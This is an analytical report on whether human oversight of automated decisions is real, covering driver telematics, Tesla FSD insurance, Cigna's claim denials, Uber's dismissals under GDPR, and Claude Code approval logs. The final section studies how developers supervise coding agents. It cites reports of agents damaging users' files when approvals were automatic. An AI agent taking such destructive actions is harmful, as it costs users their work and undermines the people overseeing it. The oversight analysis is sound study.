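Because customers volunteer for monitoring, a simple comparison between monitored and unmonitored drivers is misleading. Suppose that unmonitored drivers make 100 claims, that an equal number of volunteers would make 90 without monitoring, and that monitoring cuts the volunteers' claims by 30 per cent. The volunteers then make 90 × 0.7 = 63 claims, 37 per cent fewer than the unmonitored drivers. An insurer that attributed the whole difference to monitoring would overstate its effect by 7 percentage points, or nearly a quarter.

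Jin and Vasserman separated the two effects using data on more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. They counted liability claims, which involve another party and are therefore harder for a driver to leave unreported. They had no data on drivers before they joined the insurer, so they compared the volunteers' claims during monitoring with the same people's claims over the following year. Unmonitored customers served as a control group, in case claims were rising or falling for everyone. Before adjustment for differences such as age and car, their estimates imply roughly these numbers of claims per driver per six months:

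| | During the monitoring period | Afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 0.032 | 0.039 | +0.007 |
| Unmonitored customers | 0.045 | 0.044 | −0.001 |

After monitoring ended, the volunteers' claims rose by 0.008 relative to the control group, or 0.009 with adjustment. The adjusted figure means that volunteers made 23 per cent fewer claims in the monitored period than afterwards. The device was in the car for an average of only 142 days of that period, so scaling up to the full six months gives a reduction of 23 × 182/142, or about 30 per cent.

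After adjustment, volunteers had 0.014 fewer claims than unmonitored drivers in the first six months. Changed behaviour accounts for 0.009 of that gap, or 64 per cent, and the rest comes from safer drivers choosing to be monitored.

This method assumes that the volunteers' claims would have followed the same trend as everyone else's if monitoring had not ended. Jin and Vasserman found no difference in trend between the two groups in later, unmonitored periods, which supports the assumption. If some of the volunteers' good habits outlasted the device, the true effect is larger than 30 per cent.

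A compulsory programme may not achieve the same 30 per cent, however, because only about 10 to 20 per cent of customers completed monitoring, and those who declined may be less able or willing to change how they drive. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer would give up $93 to avoid being monitored, and that safer drivers mind it less. They cannot separate the effect of the discount from the effect of knowing that someone is collecting data.

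The rise in insurance claims after monitoring ended is a reason for caution about using temporary audits to verify supervision. A deployer that films its supervisors for a month, with their knowledge, may find them attentive but learn little about the rest of the year. The temporary record still helped distinguish safer drivers from riskier ones. In the six months after monitoring ended, the fifth of drivers with the best scores made 60 per cent fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, while the fifth with the worst scores made 40 per cent more.

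### When scores improve and when they don't

Soleymanian and colleagues studied daily driving data, rather than claims, from customers of a major American insurer who joined between 2012 and 2014. After six months with the device, customers braked hard 21 per cent less often, but they did not drive fewer miles. They improved more in states with higher premiums, where a percentage discount is worth more, which suggests that money mattered as well as feedback.

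The average driving score rose from 62.05 in the first week to 67.87 in the 26th. Cevolini and colleagues object that 15 per cent of the customers dropped out in weeks 11 and 12, so the average may have risen partly because worse drivers left. This is a fair criticism of the average, but it applies less to the main estimates, which compare each driver with their own earlier driving. A harder problem is that nobody recorded how these customers drove before they plugged in the device. Hard braking is also only related to crashes, so a 21 per cent fall in hard braking need not mean 21 per cent fewer crashes.

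Feedback seems to have much less effect without a financial reward. Cevolini and colleagues followed 498 new customers in a western European country whose insurer offered no reward for a good score. Most soon stopped looking at the app. Of the 212 with at least eight weeks of scores, 30 improved and 42 got worse, while the rest showed no clear trend. The 30 may overstate the app's effect, because the test was lenient enough that chance alone would produce about 21 apparent improvements. Among drivers with the worst initial scores, most of the clear trends were improvements, but a driver whose first week was unusually bad will tend to score better later even if their driving habits haven't changed.

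Phone use is the closest of these behaviours to inattention, and the evidence on it is mixed. In a randomised trial among an insurer's customers, *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving* found that neither weekly feedback nor a delayed payment alone changed handheld phone use. The two together cut it by 15 per cent, and doubling the payment made no further difference.

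The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (2025) tested the kind of feedback and incentives that insurers use. According to eDriving's *New research investigates if smartphone apps hold the key to safer drivers*, the 12-week programme reduced speeding by up to 13 per cent and hard braking by up to 21 per cent, but did not change handheld phone use. An insurer that saw only the braking data might have concluded that its customers were paying more attention.

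Six weeks after the feedback and payments stopped, these drivers were still speeding less and braking more gently than the control group, ScienceBlog reports. This seems to conflict with Jin and Vasserman's finding that claims rose when monitoring ended, but their drivers no longer had a device in the car. Here, the researchers had to keep recording to measure the later driving, so the drivers may still have felt watched.

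### Half price for miles with FSD on

In all of these programmes, the customer does the driving. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade began selling a policy that charges Tesla owners about half as much per mile when FSD is on. It started in Arizona and reached Oregon, Indiana and Colorado by the summer. In October Lemonade (2026) extended the offer to Teslas with an older generation of self-driving hardware.

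With the owner's permission, Lemonade gets data directly from the car and counts FSD miles separately from manual ones. Its models also account for the installed software version, according to Claims Journal (2026). But Lemonade bases the size of its FSD discount on Tesla's crash statistics, telling customers that they show FSD miles to be twice as safe as manual ones, "so they should cost 50% less". Lemonade's *Insuring Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a presentation to American state legislators, gives the same reasoning. Neither the customer explanation nor the presentation mentions any measure of whether the driver was watching the road.

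The statistics have the same weakness as a simple comparison of monitored and unmonitored drivers, because owners choose when to turn FSD on. If they use it more in good weather or light traffic, those miles would have been safer anyway. Tesla acknowledged that similar comparisons it prepared for European regulators did not control for weather, traffic or time of day and were not causal estimates.

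A flat discount also doesn't reflect how much the reduction in crashes varies by road. Lemonade cites Tesla figures showing 52 per cent fewer crashes with FSD than with manual driving overall, but only 14 per cent fewer on highways, compared with 63 per cent fewer elsewhere. A customer who uses FSD only on highways still gets half off for those miles. The insurers' association NAMIC is more cautious than Lemonade and wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before insurers price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

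Lemonade could reply that an insurer doesn't need to know why its customers crash less. If Tesla owners make half as many claims per mile with FSD on, however attentive they are, then half price is about right. Lemonade will lose money if it is wrong, so the discount is some evidence that it expects the car and driver together to be safer, though insurers sometimes underprice to win customers. The discount is not evidence that the driver is supervising, because an attentive driver and a sleeping one get the same discount for the same miles.

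Economists distinguish between how much of a risky activity people do and how much care they take while doing it. Lemonade's discount rewards customers for using FSD more, but doesn't directly reward them for watching it. It also makes intervening slightly more expensive, since a driver who takes over pays the full rate until FSD is back on, but this is unlikely to matter much. NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* puts typical per-mile rates at a few cents, so at six cents a mile, taking over for a mile costs an extra three cents. Over 1,000 miles a month, however, the discount comes to $30, which might persuade some people to use FSD when they are too tired to supervise it well.

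### How Tesla scores a lapse

Tesla's own insurance does include one measure of attention. Its Safety Score starts from a prediction of how many collisions a driver will have per million miles with FSD off:

*predicted collisions = 0.328 × 1.259^B × 1.181^D × …*

*score = 118.8 − 57.4 × predicted collisions*

*B* is the percentage of braking that is hard, and *D* is 1 if the car locked the driver out of Autosteer or FSD for inattention and 0 otherwise. The remaining terms cover speeding, turning and the other behaviours in the table. A driver with no faults scores 100. One lockout lowers that day's score to about 96.6, while one percentage point of hard braking lowers it to about 95.1.

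The penalty used to be larger. The formula in Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* implies that under version 2.2 a lockout reduced a perfect score to about 92.8. Tesla based the new formula on more than 26.5 billion miles of driving, so lockouts may predict collisions less well than it had thought. The penalty may also have shrunk because the new version predicts only collisions with FSD off, when a driver's habit of looking away from the road while using FSD may matter less.

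FSD miles automatically score 100. Tesla averages them with the manual miles, so the more a customer uses FSD, the less a lockout counts. A customer who drives 90 per cent of their miles with FSD and gets locked out every day, but is otherwise faultless, would have a combined score of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 96.6, or about 99.7. A careful driver who never uses FSD and scores 95 would do worse. Daily lockouts would barely lower the FSD user's insurance score, though nobody could keep them up for long because Tesla can suspend drivers who are repeatedly inattentive.

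Some customers instead get a simpler discount of up to 10 per cent on certain coverages. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance* says the discount depends on the share of miles they drive with FSD on.

The Safety Score does suit supervision in one respect, because Tesla ignores hard braking in the five seconds after the driver takes over. A driver who brakes sharply to correct FSD therefore loses no points, whereas a plug-in device that could not detect whether the driver or FSD was in control would count the same correction as a fault. Tesla could go further and charge more for frequent attention warnings, which would cover many more lapses than lockouts do. But the drivers in the IIHS study learned to avoid the later warnings even without a financial reward, and a discount would give them another reason to do so.

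### Insuring AI companies

Some researchers hope that insurers could regulate AI companies in a similar way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines this idea for companies that develop the most advanced AI. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a stake in the answer but did not fund the research.

Insurance creates moral hazard, but insurers can counter it by charging riskier customers more, making customers pay part of each loss, monitoring them, or refusing to cover those that don't follow certain safety practices. Trout's test is whether these efforts reduce harm by more than the insurance increases it. Trout cites sceptics who point to insurers that underpriced risks to gain customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

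The analogy with cars partly holds. An insurer that pays for a supervisor's missed errors has a reason to look at the records, and Uber's managers seem to have lacked such a reason. The insurer can also reward care before anything goes wrong. It would have to allow for selection, since the AI companies that already supervise their systems well would probably be the first to accept monitoring.

The analogy with car insurance is weakest on data. Car insurers can learn which recorded behaviours predict claims because they have so many drivers and crashes. Given how much claims vary in Jin and Vasserman's data, detecting a 30 per cent fall from 0.05 claims per driver would take roughly 7,000 drivers in each of two groups, followed for six months. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, and an insurer cannot wait for a series of catastrophes to learn which precautions work. AI systems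 also change quickly, so claims from last year's model may be a poor guide to this year's.

Insurers could collect much more data on deployers, such as firms that use AI to process applications or answer customers. There are many such firms, and their errors are often small and frequent. But Trout expects insurance to add less for small risks and for accidents that harm a company's own customers, because liability and the fear of losing business already encourage care. That argument is less convincing when the people harmed can't go elsewhere, like the welfare recipients in the Robodebt case.

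Trout argues that useful insurance for the largest AI developers is unlikely to emerge without government intervention. Trout proposes requiring these developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer or a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to want the others monitored. The requirement would rule out "pure captives", insurers owned by the company they cover, because that arrangement would leave the company largely checking itself.

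Even an independent insurer might not check supervision closely. It could give a deployer a discount for having a person approve each of an AI agent's actions, much as Lemonade does for driving with FSD on, without ever finding out whether that person reads what they approve. A driver's telematics device also reports directly to the insurer, whereas a deployer usually keeps its own logs.

Jin and Vasserman's model suggests that if regulators made a car insurer publish its monitoring data, competitors could use the data for free and the insurer would have less reason to pay drivers to take part. This problem should be smaller for AI deployers if the law requires them to keep records, because the insurer would not have to persuade them to collect the data.

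## Cigna's claim denials and Uber's driver dismissals: review put to the test

A car insurer can monitor a customer with a device in the car, but there is often no such device for someone who signs off a computer's decisions at a desk. The evidence of supervision may be little more than a written procedure, a payroll and a log of decisions. Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, said its doctors reviewed the claims that its software marked for refusal. Uber said its staff reviewed the cases of drivers whom its software suspected of fraud. The dispute is over whether what these doctors and employees did amounted to a review, not over whether they existed.

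### How Cigna refused a claim

Cigna calls its system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". After treating a patient, a doctor sends Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. The software checks whether Cigna's coverage policy accepts that diagnosis as a reason for that procedure. If it does, Cigna pays automatically; otherwise the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs, who can sign the denial. Cigna says that more than 200 diagnosis codes lead to payment for vitamin D tests.

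In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month.

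One of those 60,000 was a $350 claim from Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

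PxDx's savings depended largely on quick sign-off. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, and estimated that doing so would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, so the usual process would have cost more than it saved. Cigna also expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so patients or their doctors would bear the cost of most wrong denials.

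Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Cigna says the directors have no incentive to deny claims and that the savings go to its clients, such as employers. But an employee who is scored on the number of cases cleared has little reason to spend more time on each one.

### The capacity ceiling

Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate, but a cruder calculation does not need it. The capacity ceiling is the most time a supervisor can have spent per case on average, and it is found by dividing the hours worked by the number of cases. If the medical director with 60,000 denials worked 160 hours that month, the ceiling is

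160 × 3,600 ÷ 60,000 = 9.6 seconds.

This assumes four 40-hour weeks with no breaks and no other duties. ProPublica does not report the doctor's actual hours, but longer hours make surprisingly little difference:

| Hours worked in the month | Ceiling per case | Most cases that could have had five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 160 (40 a week) | 9.6 seconds | 3.2% |
| 240 (60 a week) | 14.4 seconds | 4.8% |
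| 720 (day and night for 30 days) | 43.2 seconds | 14.4% |

The last column matters because the ceiling is an average, and a doctor might skim most claims but study a few. If the average is *c* seconds, the share of claims that received at least *t* seconds cannot exceed *c/t*, even if the doctor spent no time on the rest. With a ceiling of 9.6 seconds, at most 1,920 of the 60,000 claims could have received five minutes or more. If a company said a doctor spent even one minute on every claim, that would be false, because it would take 1,000 hours and a month has at most 744.

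Whether 9.6 seconds refutes a claim of careful review depends on what the review was supposed to involve. That is too little time to open and read a patient's file, but it may be enough to compare two codes with a policy the doctor knows by heart, particularly if the same mismatch has come up hundreds of times that week. Cigna describes something close to this quick comparison in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions. Cigna says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", and could then approve the denial.

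By Cigna's own description, the review could be quick. But it largely repeated the comparison the software had already made. A doctor doing this might catch a fault in the software, but not a case like van Terheyden's, where the relevant fact was in the medical record.

Having enough time to review each case doesn't confirm that anyone reviewed it. Suppose another insurer gives each doctor only 320 claims a month, which allows 30 minutes for each. The doctors might read every file, or they might approve each denial in ten seconds. Uber's operator in Tempe supervised only one car, yet looked down for a third of the time it was moving. Recording how long each file stays open helps only a little, because a file can stay open while the doctor does something else. And if the employer sets a minimum viewing time, staff can leave files open that long without reading them.

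The ceiling is still a good first check because it needs only payroll hours and a count of decisions, which most companies already keep. A regulator should use the hours and decisions of the whole team, since a company could otherwise make each person's workload look lighter by spreading the signatures over more names.

### How many reviewers a claim implies

The same arithmetic shows how many staff a promised review would need. Spending five minutes on each of 60,000 denials would take 5,000 hours, which is about a month of full-time work for 31 doctors instead of one. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list behind PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection manually would mean hiring many more medical directors. Before a system goes into use, when there are no outcomes to examine, a regulator could compare the number of staff needed with the number planned.

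Ratios of staff to machines need more care when people step in only on request, as remote assistants for driverless cars may do. Suppose one assistant serves 40 cars, and each car needs two minutes of help every two hours. The requests take up only 40 minutes of each hour, but if they arrive at random, some will overlap. The average wait for help will then be about two minutes even if every request takes exactly two minutes to handle, and longer if some requests take much more time than others. The delay could matter if a car is stopped on a railway crossing, though it may not if the car is parked. It is therefore worth asking for waiting times as well as the ratio.

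### Cigna's reply

In July 2023, Cigna (2023) answered that PxDx "works through software (not artificial intelligence or an algorithm)" and that patients had already been treated by the time of the review. Cigna adds on its website that the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It also says that doctors can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code, and that doctors in its network should not bill patients for refused claims.

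Some of these are good points about how much harm a wrong denial does, but they don't show that a doctor reviewed the denial. It also doesn't matter much here whether PxDx counts as AI, because people can rubber-stamp a lookup table's output as easily as a neural network's.

Cigna also says it pays 94 per cent of the claims in this process automatically. No doctor needed to look at those claims, so the figure doesn't measure human review. A more useful figure would be how often medical directors decided to pay a claim despite a mismatch. ProPublica could not establish how many of these claims the directors paid or denied, and Cigna does not appear to have published those numbers.

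Appeals offer some evidence of errors, but not much if few people appeal. Suppose 6,000 of the 60,000 denials (10 per cent) were wrong, and 5 per cent of the wrongly denied patients appealed and won. Cigna would reverse 300 denials and could truthfully say that it had reversed only 0.5 per cent of the total. People with a strong case might appeal more often than this, which would narrow the gap between the reversal rate and the error rate.

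A random sample would avoid this problem. If outside doctors re-examined 300 denials with the full medical records and found 10 per cent of them wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between about 7 and 14 per cent. They would need to separate denials that were medically wrong from those where the patient's doctor had entered the wrong code, since Cigna is less to blame for coding errors.

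### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. They allege that its doctors rubber-stamped denials, and that this breached Cigna's duties under the federal law on workplace benefits and violated a California law that allows only licensed physicians to decide what is medically necessary. Cigna says the patients misunderstand PxDx and that the evidence will show the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate.

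In March 2025 the judge dismissed the patients' claim for benefits under their plans but let the claims about Cigna's duties and California's unfair-competition law go ahead. By Cigna's account of the ruling, the patients could not point to anything in their plans that prohibited a system like PxDx. Three of the six original plaintiffs also dropped out then because they lacked standing to sue. According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), another left in August 2026, leaving two.

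The court has not yet ruled on how the doctors worked. The parties say in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, that Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed March 2027 as the deadline for arguments over whether the plaintiffs may represent other patients, and an earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. Lawyers in this case and a similar one in Connecticut are questioning Cigna's witnesses jointly. The underlying logs are still not public more than three years after ProPublica published its figure, which Cigna denies.

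### Article 22 and the Uber drivers

The presence of a human reviewer matters more under European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

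Article 22 restricts only decisions that are "solely" automated, so it does not apply if a person was meaningfully involved. This gives companies a strong reason to say that someone was involved, which is why the EU guidelines warn against fabricating human involvement.

Uber relied on this argument when four drivers challenged the permanent closure of their accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that its software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud and that two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond those the software provided. Both had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

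Requiring two people to agree helps only if they judge separately. If each independently spots half of the software's false accusations, a quarter get past both. If the second employee just follows the first, half get through, though the file carries two names in either case.

An Amsterdam court accepted in March 2021 that Uber's driver dismissals had meaningful human oversight, according to a news report republished by LatestLaws. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati explains that Uber had not shown how its employees influenced these decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them respond. TaxiPoint quotes the court as saying that the human intervention was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

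The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber said it had interviewed the driver in person before closing the account, and the driver did not dispute this. The court thought this made real human intervention sufficiently plausible.

An interview is better evidence than a signature because it takes somebody's time and can bring out facts that the software never had. It doesn't prove that the interviewer was willing to change the outcome, and a company could hold scripted interviews just to satisfy a court. In the other three cases, Uber claimed that its employees had reviewed the files but could not back this up, so the court did not need to establish that the employees had ignored them. Uber might have supported its claim with notes the two employees made at the time on what they checked beyond the software's warning, or with figures on how many suspected drivers the team had cleared.

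Uber also argued that explaining its decisions would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters avoid detection. The court did not accept that this justified giving the three drivers no explanation. In October 2023, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the April ruling, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply.

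### The 2026 fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for a different set of decisions. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that assisted with the case, software had temporarily closed the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud, and had temporarily or permanently closed those of drivers with low ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", whereas the 2023 case was about whether the employees' involvement was meaningful.

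Uber is appealing. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent closures, Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. There is a reasonable case for suspending an account immediately if the driver may currently be defrauding passengers. A company could then have someone check the suspension within the hour, although the Dutch authority's position is that a person should review the case first.

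Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it closed only 126 accounts in Europe for low ratings in 2021. This may be a fair objection to the size of the fine, but one person spending an hour on each account could have reviewed them all in less than a month. If the authority is right that nobody reviewed these closures, a shortage of staff is a poor excuse. There may have been far more temporary suspensions, but neither side appears to have published a count.

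PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) notes that the conduct ran from 2018 to 2022 and that, according to the authority, Uber has since stopped it.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

The Dutch authority had already tried to spell out what a reviewer should do. It published a consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March and the final guidance in July. The draft sets no minimum review time, on the grounds that "there is no ideal time unit" and that the right amount depends on the context. It suggests instead that organisations ask how long reviewers usually have, how that compares with the stakes, how many cases they handle a day, and whether they have a quota. The usual review time and the daily caseload are enough to calculate a capacity ceiling.

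Besides having enough time, reviewers should be able to consider relevant facts that the algorithm did not use, and to contact the person concerned if something looks odd. They also need the authority to overrule the algorithm, and should use that authority when necessary. In one of the draft's examples, a manager sees at once that a warning about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but has never learned how to change it in the system. If the former employees' account of PxDx is accurate, Cigna's medical directors would have failed the requirements on information as well as time, although the GDPR does not govern an American insurer's decisions about American patients.

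The authority also proposes practical tests. A reviewer can decide several cases before seeing the algorithm's answers, so that the organisation can compare the two. If reviewers often disagree with the algorithm when they decide first, but almost never when they see its answer first, they are probably deferring to it. Including randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not flag keeps reviewers from assuming that everyone they review is a suspect. A simpler measure is how often reviewers reject the algorithm's outcome, which PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* describes as a starting point for evaluation.

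None of this binds a court, and the authority says the draft is not a checklist. But the authority has applied the same standard to the government. According to a response from the Dutch tax office, the Belastingdienst, the authority was concerned that meaningful human intervention did not always follow when software selected a taxpayer for attention, or that the tax office could not yet demonstrate it. Like Uber in 2023, the tax office would have to carry out the review and produce evidence of it.

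In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land explains that a company could then fully automate a decision even where a human could have made it. If this became law, companies would have less reason to employ reviewers, but also less reason to pretend that their reviewers do more than sign off on decisions.

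## Claude Code: what approval logs reveal about supervising software agents

Cigna and Uber have published few records of what their reviewers did, so outsiders know little about it. Coding agents leave much fuller records, because they may stop dozens of times in a session to ask the developer for permission to continue. Software can log each request and answer. The developer is the supervisor, and the developer's employer is usually the deployer. The company that makes the agent also sees some of the records, and Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, has published several analyses of them.

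### How the agent asks, and what the log keeps

A coding agent works in small steps called tool calls, such as reading a file, changing one or running a shell command (an instruction to the operating system). *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before every file change and shell command. The developer could approve the step, refuse it, or tell Claude Code not to ask again about commands of that kind. Developers can also write rules that always allow certain commands, approve or reject a plan before the work starts, interrupt the agent while it works, or turn off all approval prompts.

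Many developers use these shortcuts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands. Some of these rules allow any Python script to run, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

Approval prompts can be hard to judge because they show a command rather than its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both).

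A log can record the command, the time and the answer, but it can't show whether the developer read the command before approving it. The developer can have spent at most the time between the prompt and the click reviewing that request. A standing rule can also approve a request without anybody seeing it, so a useful log has to record who or what gave each approval.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. A "turn" lasts from the user's message until the agent stops working.

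| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

These figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Many lighter users will have stopped long before that. Some of the difference between the columns may therefore come from comparing different kinds of people, rather than from the same people changing as they gain experience. Claude Code's settings also affected the figures, because new users started with manual approval and had to turn it off.

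Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made by agents that other companies build on its models. About 73 per cent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Human involvement was less common in complex work, falling from 87 per cent of calls in the simplest tasks to 67 per cent in the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also set them harder tasks.

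Claude made these classifications because privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the data. In checks against data that staff could inspect, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats 73 per cent as an upper bound on the share of calls with a human in the loop. If Claude was wrong about a tenth of the calls it counted towards that figure, the true share would be about 66 per cent.

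That upper bound applies only to involvement that is visible around the tool call. Anthropic can't see later steps, such as a customer's staff reviewing the agent's work before using it, so people may check some of the remaining 27 per cent. It also can't reliably group a customer's calls into sessions or tell whether an action was real or part of a test. The sample counts calls rather than agents, so an agent that makes 200 calls counts 200 times as much as an agent that makes one. The 73 per cent of calls could therefore come from a much larger or smaller share of deployments.

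### More monitoring, or less scrutiny?

Anthropic thinks users supervise differently as they gain experience. Newer users check each step beforehand and so have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since a developer who watches the work and tests the result may catch more than one who clicks through a hundred prompts. Data from Anthropic's own employees offers some support. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If they had just stopped paying attention, failures would probably have increased, but the model was also improving over those months, and Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

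The published rates fit a loss of scrutiny just as well. Developers who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing a prompt or interrupting, but once they turn the prompts off, they can only interrupt. If a newer user gets five prompts per turn, refuses 7 per cent of them and interrupts 5 per cent of turns, that makes 0.35 refusals and 0.05 interruptions, or 0.40 stops per turn. An experienced user with full auto-approval who interrupts 9 per cent of turns makes 0.09 stops per turn, less than a quarter as many. Turns may also get longer with experience. If an experienced user's turns contain twice as many actions, that user interrupts slightly less often per action than the newer user.

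Users often interrupt Claude for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Anthropic found that 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 per cent, the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

Developers also correct agents without interrupting them. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 sessions with several companies' coding agents from developers who agreed to share them. Users interrupted in 4.5 per cent of turns, which is close to Anthropic's figure for newer users. In another 45.7 per cent, they pushed back afterwards with a correction, rejection or report of failure. A company that counted only interruptions would have missed about nine-tenths of these interventions.

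Baumann and colleagues found the same ambiguity in how much of the agent's code developers kept. When the agent wrote almost all of the code that went into the project, developers kept 65 per cent of what it produced, compared with 56 per cent when they wrote some of the code too. They note that the higher rate could reflect better output or less scrutiny. The nearly all-agent sessions also introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as those where developers wrote some of the code. This suggests less scrutiny, though agent-written code may have had more flaws to begin with.

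Randomised tests can help explain why engineers intervene less often. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that helps coding agents recover from their own mistakes. In a live comparison with a control group, the system cut engineers' interventions per session by 4.2 per cent and reduced the share of tool calls that failed from 5.29 to 5.07 per cent. If the two groups of engineers were equally attentive to start with, the fall in interventions probably reflects fewer problems. *Wink* calls interventions a direct measure of the oversight required, but they measure only the oversight that took place. Engineers who see fewer failures may also start to watch less closely.

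To tell the two explanations of Anthropic's figures apart, one would need data on errors as well as on what users did:

| Measure | If users monitor actively | If users have stopped checking |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and interruptions per 100 harmful actions | Steady or rising | Falling |
| Time from a harmful action to the interruption | Short | Long, or no interruption |
| Errors found in review before release | Steady, for similar work | Falling, for similar work |
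| Errors found after release | Steady or falling | Rising |

These comparisons need the same users, similar tasks, and agents of similar quality, because a better agent makes fewer errors to find. The first two also require someone to know which actions were harmful. A deployer could arrange this by planting known errors.

### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 70 are harmful. One reviewer reads them all and refuses exactly those 70. Another refuses 70 at random, and can expect to catch

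70 × 70/1,000 = 4.9,

or about five. Both have an approval rate of 93 per cent, but the first has a detection rate of 100 per cent and the second 7 per cent. The second reviewer also blocks about 65 harmless requests, so a deployer could distinguish the two by examining a sample of refusals. A sample of approvals would work too, but would have to be larger, since only about 7 per cent of the second reviewer's approvals were harmful.

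The approval rate sometimes limits how many harmful requests a reviewer can catch. By August 2026 the reported rate had risen to 97 per cent. At that rate, a reviewer refuses only 30 of 1,000 requests, so if 70 were harmful, the reviewer could catch at most 30 of them, or 43 per cent. If only ten were harmful, the same reviewer could have caught anywhere from none to all of them.

The rise from 93 to 97 per cent does not show that users became less careful, because the agent may have made fewer bad requests or the most cautious users may have changed how they worked. The count also excludes requests covered by standing rules and all requests from sessions with the prompts turned off.

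Anthropic notes that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, and takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may well be right, because a plan comes at a natural pause and describes what the agent intends to do. But the gap may also arise because people reject plans when they prefer another approach, and they seldom have a reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder.

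### Whether people find the errors

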